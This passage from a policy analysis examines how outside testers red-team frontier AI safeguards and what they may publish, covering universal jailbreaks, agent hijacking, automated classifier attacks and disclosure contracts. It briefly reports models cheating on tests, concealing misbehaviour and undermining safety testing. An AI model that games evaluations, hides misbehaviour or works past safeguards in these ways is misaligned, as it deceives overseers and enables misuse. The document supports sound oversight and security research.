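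| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | UK AISI's jailbreaks in every round | Apparently nothing about the safeguards | What CAISI tested and found |

The company therefore usually decides what the public reads about its failures, and when. When CNAS wrote about how the government should handle jailbreaks, it relied on Anthropic's system card for UK AISI's results on Fable 5. FAR.AI, which had not needed permission to test, named the companies when it published its results.

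Davies has said that outsiders find it hard to follow the state of jailbreaking because system cards, academic papers and social media posts conflict.

### Reasons for silence

Testers withhold some details because readers could use them to repeat the attack. This risk is clearest for prompts and code. It falls once a fix works, although the same attack may still succeed against another company's model.

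National security can justify withholding information for much longer. The nuclear agency's list of warning signs in conversations draws on weapons knowledge that will still be dangerous in decades. Outsiders can rarely check a national security justification, and sometimes the company can't either. Anthropic says the order against Fable 5 gave no specific details of the government's concern.

Commercial secrets include the design of a classifier and the date of a launch. They are more useful to competitors than to criminals, and some, such as launch dates, soon stop being secret.

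A developer's access terms can also prevent testers from disclosing their findings. Developers use these terms to protect dangerous details and trade secrets, but a broadly worded contract also covers results that are merely embarrassing.

Findings can also be withheld for political reasons. The Decoder describes a US government red-teaming exercise in which participants found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. The organisers completed a report but never published it. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that the report was withheld to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration.

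### When UK AISI names a model

AISI, the British institute, set out its policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). It keeps its methods confidential so that nobody can manipulate the tests, for instance by training a model on the questions. It publishes only selected results and restricts proprietary, sensitive and national security information.

AISI's first results, in May 2024, identified five models only by colour. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers did not know the models' names or whether the institute had tested the latest versions. Later that year the institute named Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in joint evaluations with its American counterpart. In December 2025 it again left models unnamed in its Frontier AI Trends Report, which covers two years of testing, so readers can't tell which model's safeguards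 testers broke in 10 minutes and which model's took them more than seven hours. AISI said it wanted to show broad trends, not to compare particular models or developers.

In 2026 the AI Security Institute named Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the titles of its posts. It also compared the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with those of leading closed models. Anyone can download GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the institute did not depend on their developers for access. That may have made it easier to publish an unflattering comparison, though the institute has not given this as a reason.

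The one good security argument for withholding a model's name is that an attacker who knew which model's safeguards failed in 10 minutes would target that model first. But a hospital or bank choosing a model needs the same information, as do officials deciding which company to press for improvements. The case for withholding the name is much weaker once the developer has fixed the safeguards.

The institute has also published safeguard research that names the targets. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, February 2026) describes an automated attack against the strongest classifiers. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI at least six weeks before publication, and both companies reproduced the attack with the institute's help and began work on defences. The researchers withheld the attack prompts, the code and significant details of the method.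 To check that they had withheld enough, they watched experienced engineers try to rebuild the attack from the public paper, and found that this would take substantial further research.

### What testers may publish

The 2025 system card for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did not make clear whether an outside firm had been free to publish a damaging result. Four months later, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with organisations that assess its models before release. An assessor may publish non-commercial research if it contains no confidential information and OpenAI approves the text in writing first. Confidential information includes the terms of the contract, unreleased models, their answers, and anything the assessor discovers by using them.

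A model version counts as unreleased if OpenAI has not made it public by the proposed publication date. OpenAI lends testers helpful-only versions that it does not offer to the public, so results from them can remain confidential after the public model launches. An assessor would therefore need OpenAI's permission to publish a comparison of a jailbroken model's answers with those of a helpful-only version.

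One contract excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. It refers to the parties by different names from the other excerpts, so it may come from a different contract, and some assessors may have no time limit on confidentiality. Even with the limit, findings about an unreleased version that a company shared in July 2025 could stay private until July 2027, when customers would be using a version several generations newer.

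OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depends on the result. The accuracy check is reasonable because outsiders can misunderstand how a system works. But companies and testers often disagree about how serious a jailbreak is, and a reviewer could treat that disagreement as a factual error. The excerpts do not describe a way to appeal.

The research organisation METR gives the best account of how the review works in practice. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential material. METR made no changes to its conclusions or tone because of the review, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information.

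METR added that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and for that reason told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In the published post, METR reported that Sol cheated on its tests more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same software, and mentioned incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI might have preferred to leave these findings out, so their publication is good evidence that it did not use its power to remove criticism in this case. METR is also well known enough to object publicly if a company tried to do so, which would be harder for a small firm that depended on the company's fees.

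METR had already attached the same notice to its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Lucas Sato of METR said the cuts to its earlier GPT-5 report were details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. A list like this lets readers judge whether the missing material could have changed the conclusion, and it puts almost no burden on the developer.

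People who break safeguards through bounties often work under stricter terms than METR did when it measured capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids hunters to disclose "even resolved ones" without the company's express consent. It is unclear whether a hunter whose jailbreak also works on another company's model may warn that company. Anthropic's programme for Fable 5 is more open, which shows that the stricter terms are a choice.

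### What outsiders can check in a system card

The public relies heavily on developers' own documents, so it matters whether outsiders can verify them. In June 2026 the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS), part of the Norwegian research institute Simula and unrelated to the American CAISI, assessed the transparency, verifiability and reporting practices of the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISS did not test the models, but compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

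Simula's summary, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or private evaluation methods, and others need very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't select. The researchers found similar practices at the other companies. They thought Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (a model having seen test questions during training). But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

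Simula's most serious criticism was that Anthropic played down unfavourable results by placing them beneath a reassuring headline in the Mythos 5 card. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research by working against attempts to test its behaviour. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection. Simula says OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5 contain comparable declines. Readers can check the criticism of Anthropic without access to the model, because it concerns how the card presents the results.

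The researchers also identified a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. This may be sensible protection, but it makes outside testing harder because an evaluator who doesn't know about the safeguard could mistake the lower performance for a lack of ability.

Outside testers also leave out information that others need. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting test results in a standard form, gathers 213 published results for GPT-5. Of these, 202 omit the temperature (which controls how random the answers are), the maximum length of a reply, or both. Only 11 results include both, so at least 175 of the 186 produced by organisations other than OpenAI (94 per cent) are incomplete. Three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7 to 98.9 per cent on the same set of mathematics problems, and readers can't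 work out why without the settings.

Safeguard results are harder to verify than benchmark scores. Anyone with an account can at least try a public benchmark on a released model, but outsiders can't test a company's claim that it has fixed a secret jailbreak.

### The argument for secrecy

Those who favor keeping findings private argue that publishing a bypass helps attackers, while reporting it privately gives the developer time to fix it. They also argue that developers act on private reports, so publication adds little, and that developers, who give access voluntarily, might stop if testers embarrassed them. On this view, findings should stay with the tester, the developer and perhaps the government.

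Publishing a working prompt helps attackers, but most facts about a test are much less useful to them. OpenAI disclosed that experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. Attackers learn from this that a search is likely to succeed, which they probably assumed already. It is harder to decide whether to publish the kind of weakness, because that shows attackers where to start. Testers can check how much a description gives away by having skilled people try to rebuild the attack from it, as UK AISI did, but this can't rule out that a better-funded team with more time would succeed.

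Developers need time to repair a weakness, which supports delaying publication until a set date. In software security, researchers traditionally waited a few months before publishing and could warn other affected companies in the meantime. An end date matters more when a weakness has no complete repair, since the delay might otherwise last indefinitely. UK AISI faced this problem with its automated attack and decided to publish. Davies and colleagues reasoned that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring similar ideas, while many defenders did not know they had to prepare for such attacks.

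Developers sometimes act quickly on private reports, as OpenAI did when CAISI hijacked ChatGPT Agent. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that even with FAR.AI, which has contacts at many companies, developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a repair. Publishing repair times would at least let outsiders see which companies are slow.

Reporting findings to governments only partly makes up for withholding them from the public. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), the AI Security Institute's findings feed into its work with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. Those officials can press a company in private. Customers don't have that option, and neither they nor legislators can tell whether officials have used it. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors with secure access to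 confidential material check companies' claims, so that a developer could keep its trade secrets and the public wouldn't have to take its word. The auditors would still need permission to publish their conclusions.

The risk of losing access is the best argument for secrecy, because neither institute can compel a developer to cooperate. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI in September 2026, but there is no public evidence that the institute's publications were the reason. OpenAI reported UK AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 in its own system card, so developers can evidently tolerate unfavorable results. They would have less to fear from publication if every company agreed before testing on the same short list of facts to be published. Developers could not then choose only the flattering results afterwards, and no company would look worse merely for being more open.

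That list could leave out everything an attacker would want to copy. Suppose two people test the homework helper. Without showing pupils how to get an answer, they could publish that they attacked the version of 3 March for 12 hours, with bans switched off and the classifier's scores visible, and found one universal jailbreak, which worked on 38 of 40 questions. They could add that on 20 March they tried the jailbreak and its variations 300 times against the repaired version, without success.

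Each of these facts affects how to read the others. Twelve hours of testing with access to the classifier's scores might be equivalent to weeks of testing without them. The version tested matters because the retest of GPT-5.5 failed because the copy was faulty. The number of attempts matters because a jailbreak that fails in all 10 attempts could still have a true success rate as high as 26 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

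Some groundwork for a shared list exists. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian government recommends stating a test's purpose and the kind of user it was meant to represent, such as an ordinary customer or a malicious expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* is a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, written in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. If experts can agree on what to publish about dangerous biology, they can probably agree on what to publish about testing hours and retests. But the AI Security Institute reported that in February 2026 the international network of government AI institutes still considered what evaluators should share an open question.

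A failed retest is the hardest result to publish, because it shows attackers that the weakness is still there. Testers could withhold it while the developer tries again. But without a deadline, a developer could leave the weakness unfixed and never have to disclose it, so the tester and the developer would need to agree on a publication date before testing begins.

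## What outside testing adds to the developers' own

Because developers and testers leave out facts, it is also hard to judge how much outside testing helps. Supporters argue that outsiders find weaknesses the developers' own staff miss. The cases support this, but less strongly than the number of broken safeguards suggests, because developers rarely list the weaknesses their own staff found.

Outside testers also differ in how independent they are of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026), the paper on the flaw-reporting tool of that name, describes a range from a developer's own staff, through contractors, to independent testers. It credits independent testers with involving more people, covering more problems, having no conflict of interest and responding quickly. The government institutes fall between contractors and independent testers, because developers don't pay them but do decide what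 they may see.

### Inside effort and outside findings

In this table, the developer's own effort includes work by people it paid.

| Model | Developer's own effort | Outside finding | How fair the comparison is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Bounties and automated attacks | UK AISI and CAISI found five kinds of weakness | Poor: the institutes saw classifier scores, and nobody published their hours |
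| ChatGPT Agent, biology | 16 biologists, and a share of 5,000 hours of testing | UK AISI found seven universal attacks | Poor: UK AISI had more access, and many of the biologists' submissions were not jailbreaks |
| ChatGPT Agent, hijacking | Several hired security organisations | CAISI hijacked the agent about half the time | Unknown: OpenAI did not publish what it asked the organisations to look for |
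| GPT-5 | A share of the same 5,000 hours | UK AISI found a jailbreak that evaded every layer | Partly fair: the goal was similar, but UK AISI knew more about the monitors |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid campaigns of unknown length | UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in six hours | Poor: OpenAI's result is for the final version, which UK AISI could not test |
| Claude Fable 5 | Automated attacks and over 1,000 hours of bounty work, mostly on Opus 4.8 | UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak; Amazon got past a borderline block | Partly fair for UK AISI, which attacked the final safeguards; poor for Amazon, which had a different goal |
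| GPT-5.6 | 700,000 GPU hours and four paid teams | UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round | The fairest: the paid teams had similar access and the same goal, though perhaps not the same versions |

OpenAI counted the 5,000 hours across three campaigns against its biological safeguards, in addition to UK AISI's work. OpenAI did not publish UK AISI's hours, so readers cannot calculate which group found more per hour. The table omits FAR.AI's ranking because the ranking did not cover Google's and SpaceXAI's testing of their own models.

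The testing of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that outside testers find weaknesses developers miss, because OpenAI's own search was large and its paid teams could also read the monitor's reasoning.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the hacking test ExploitBench, after the model had worked for an average of 27 turns. Nobody disguised the task, so the result measures how well the safeguards recognise open hacking, but it doesn't show how well they resist deception. The card's summary calls the safeguards "extremely difficult" to break, but UK AISI had a jailbreak for single questions within hours. Both can be true if Anthropic means that the safeguards are difficult to break on long tasks.

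The order of testing also makes outside testers look better by comparison. A developer usually fixes what its staff find before handing the system over, so outside testers find only what the staff missed. Nobody counts the weaknesses that the staff found and outside testers would have missed.

A fairer test would have both groups attack the same version without repairs in between, then compare their lists. Suppose the homework helper's staff find 12 ways to make it give answers, outside testers find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The outsiders found a third of the staff's weaknesses (4 of 12). If they found a third of all weaknesses, the total would be about

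12 × 10 ÷ 4 = 30.

The two groups together found 18 weaknesses, so about 12 would remain. The estimate assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice both groups find the obvious ones, which makes the overlap larger and the estimate too low. No developer in these cases has published the overlap, although doing so would not help an attacker.

### What the Trends Report found

UK AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 is based on research into more than 30 systems. AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

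The best-known result compares the unnamed model that took 10 minutes to break with the later one that took more than seven hours, which AISI describes as a fortyfold increase in effort. Both attacks were designed to get help with biological weapons. The public attack on the older model worked on 98 per cent of requests, and the new attack on the later one worked on 89 per cent.

A difference this large is unlikely to be luck. If both models took equally long to break on average, and the testers had a constant chance of success in each minute, the second search would last at least 42 times as long as the first only 1 time in 43. But AISI chose this pair from a larger set, and it does not say whether one company made both models. If two companies did, the increase could reflect differences between them rather than progress over time.

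The time testers needed to find a jailbreak varied widely between companies. For two recent models, a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 30 minutes at one company and more than ten times as long at another. Times also varied by type of misuse within a single model, where a jailbreak for biological requests took five hours and one for another kind of misuse took 10 minutes. A model that anyone can download took 20 minutes to jailbreak. Some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak.

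AISI also found that models' scores on a science test, a measure of capability, explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in how well they resisted attackers in Gray Swan's 2025 contest (R² = 0.097). A more capable model can even be easier to attack, for instance if it can decode messages that the weaker model monitoring it cannot. AISI concluded that a safeguard's strength depends mostly on how much effort and money the developer puts into it.

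If experts can break every system, better safeguards help by delaying misuse. AISI expects dangerous abilities to become cheaper to reproduce over time, and strong protection on the leading models gives governments and defenders more time to prepare.

The institute had published no second edition by late November 2026, but it had released later results one model at a time. These suggest that hacking safeguards have improved since the 10-minute result for non-biological misuse, because GPT-5.5's took six hours to break. They don't show that the time has kept rising, since UK AISI often needed only hours for GPT-5.6 as well. The testers, methods and tasks also changed between results.

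### Rare expertise

The nuclear classifier is the best example of a safeguard built on expertise that a company could not have hired, because the knowledge was secret. Anthropic also credits government testers with deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system and how). It says they questioned its assumptions about what evidence it needed, how it monitored its products and how quickly it could respond.

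Most of the published jailbreaks needed no state secrets. Members of the public used ciphers and prompt injection against Anthropic's classifiers, as the institutes later did. OpenAI hired biologists directly. Governments may also struggle to supply this expertise. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that most have difficulty recruiting and keeping enough specialists and matching the speed of the private sector.

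CAISI's hijacking of ChatGPT Agent falls between these cases. A company could also have combined specialists in computer security and AI agents in one team, but the organisations OpenAI hired had missed the flaws that CAISI found.

### Independence

*Frontier AI Auditing* gives two reasons a company's own staff may miss or play down a problem. Members of a close team tend to suppress their doubts, and safety staff can face pressure to narrow a test or approve a product early to meet a launch date.

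None of these cases shows a developer's staff hiding a weakness that outsiders then exposed, and people paid by the developers also broke safeguards. Independence seems to matter more after a weakness is found, when somebody has to decide how serious it is and whether to release the model. UK AISI could confirm publicly that nobody had verified GPT-5.5's repair, but it had no power over the release.

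Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that the leading developers largely control what outsiders assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public learns. Government testers have another problem because they answer to politicians. CAISI is part of the department that forced Fable 5 off the market, so whatever CAISI concluded, the public had reason to wonder whether political pressure had influenced it.

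*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists remedies including paying for audits from a common fund, having a regulator rotate the assessors, and giving assessors a legal right to publish critical findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators who work inside a company keep editorial control. The company could remove sensitive details but not unfavourable conclusions, and the evaluators would tell readers whether a removal affected the findings.

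### Familiarity across releases

Testers who return for each new model can reuse what they learned from the last one, as UK AISI could with OpenAI's two-stage monitors. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so a weakness in one model's safeguards would probably exist in the other's. Anthropic found that sustained work helped the institutes discover more complex weaknesses, and OpenAI also thought it could be more useful than a single pre-launch test.

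But a developer's own staff have even more continuity than outside testers, and nobody can withdraw their access, as Anthropic did to UK AISI when it withheld Mythos 5.1. Familiarity with a system also conflicts with independence, because rotating assessors would stop them from becoming too friendly with a company, but each new team would have to learn the system again.

The same outside team can attack several companies' safeguards over the years, which a developer's own staff cannot easily do. The large differences in the Trends Report come from this kind of work. In principle, testers could also tell one company about a good defence they saw at another, as far as their confidentiality agreements allow.

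### Credibility

Americans seem to want outside experts involved. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac poll in which 86 per cent supported compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed AI development. In a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes licensed independent verifiers, 56 per cent trusted independent experts to develop limits on AI. Neither poll shows that people believe the results of any particular test.

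The UK government (2025) said it published the Trends Report partly to build trust. Its announcement was more cheerful than the findings. The government wrote that "huge strides are being made", though it also acknowledged that every tested system remained vulnerable. A government that wants its tests to reassure people has to be equally willing to publish alarming results.

Credible outside testers could also settle whether a reported jailbreak is a false alarm. Kovacs reports that Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said that some of the outputs did not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Such a mix-up is easy because Fable 5 can pass blocked requests to an Opus model, although Anthropic's apps tell users when this happens. But Anthropic was judging a complaint about its own product,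 and an outside body with access to the logs could have given a more convincing answer.

Other governments take the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) seriously enough to work with it. In 2026 it announced closer cooperation with Germany and Australia and published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with CAISI. This cooperation doesn't mean that governments accept one another's results in place of their own. The White House's reported request to put American testing before British testing suggests that they don't.

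### The main objections

Developers choose which version outsiders test, when they test it and often which questions they ask. This weakens a good result much more than a bad one. If testers break a version the company picked because it was favourable, the finding is still important, but if they fail, the choice of version may be the reason. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to the version and use that the testers examined, and would require a new review after an update. Regular compulsory tests would also give developers less control over dates. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require tests every six months, but it covers the management of catastrophic risks in general, not only safeguards. California's new law on independent verifiers, SB 813, sets conditions for becoming a verifier but does not require developers to use one.

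Testers also depend on the developers' goodwill. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements on developers. This may keep companies willing to cooperate, but it leaves the institute with no recourse when one declines. Voluntary testing also puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they bear the delay and embarrassment while competitors that decline avoid both. The institute's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 suggest that it did not soften its attacks to protect its access, but outsiders can't tell whether it held back in unpublished cases.

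Testers who advise on repairs may end up judging their own work. UK AISI spent the summer helping to strengthen OpenAI's biological safeguards, and then thought they had become substantially stronger. Bias is a greater concern in a favourable judgement like this than in a report of a working jailbreak, which OpenAI could reproduce. A second team that had no part in the repairs could check the judgement.

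A failed attack proves little about whether a weakness exists, but it can show that finding one takes a long time. If testers search for 60 hours without success, and their chance of success is the same in each hour, then with 95 per cent confidence the average search takes at least 60 ÷ ln 20, or about 20 hours. This rules out a safeguard that such a team would usually break in a working day, but not one that it would usually break within a week.

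The most serious gap in the evidence is that nobody has published a controlled comparison between models that outsiders tested and models they did not. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood attack, while Google's and SpaceXAI's did not. Anthropic and OpenAI also have the longest public record of letting the institutes attack their safeguards. But they may simply have spent more on protection, and companies that care about safeguards are probably more willing to let outsiders test them.

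Individual repairs are better evidence of what outside testing adds. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards because of a jailbreak the institutes found, and OpenAI closed routes around its moderation that UK AISI had discovered. The companies' staff might have found these weaknesses themselves a month or a year later, so the benefit of outside testing is the time it saved, which nobody has measured.

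A developer could run the missing experiment by making two copies of a safeguard, having outsiders test one and its own staff test the other for the same number of hours, and then repairing both. New teams would then attack the two copies without knowing which was which. The experiment would need several teams, because the time needed to find a jailbreak varies so much that a single pair of results could easily mislead.
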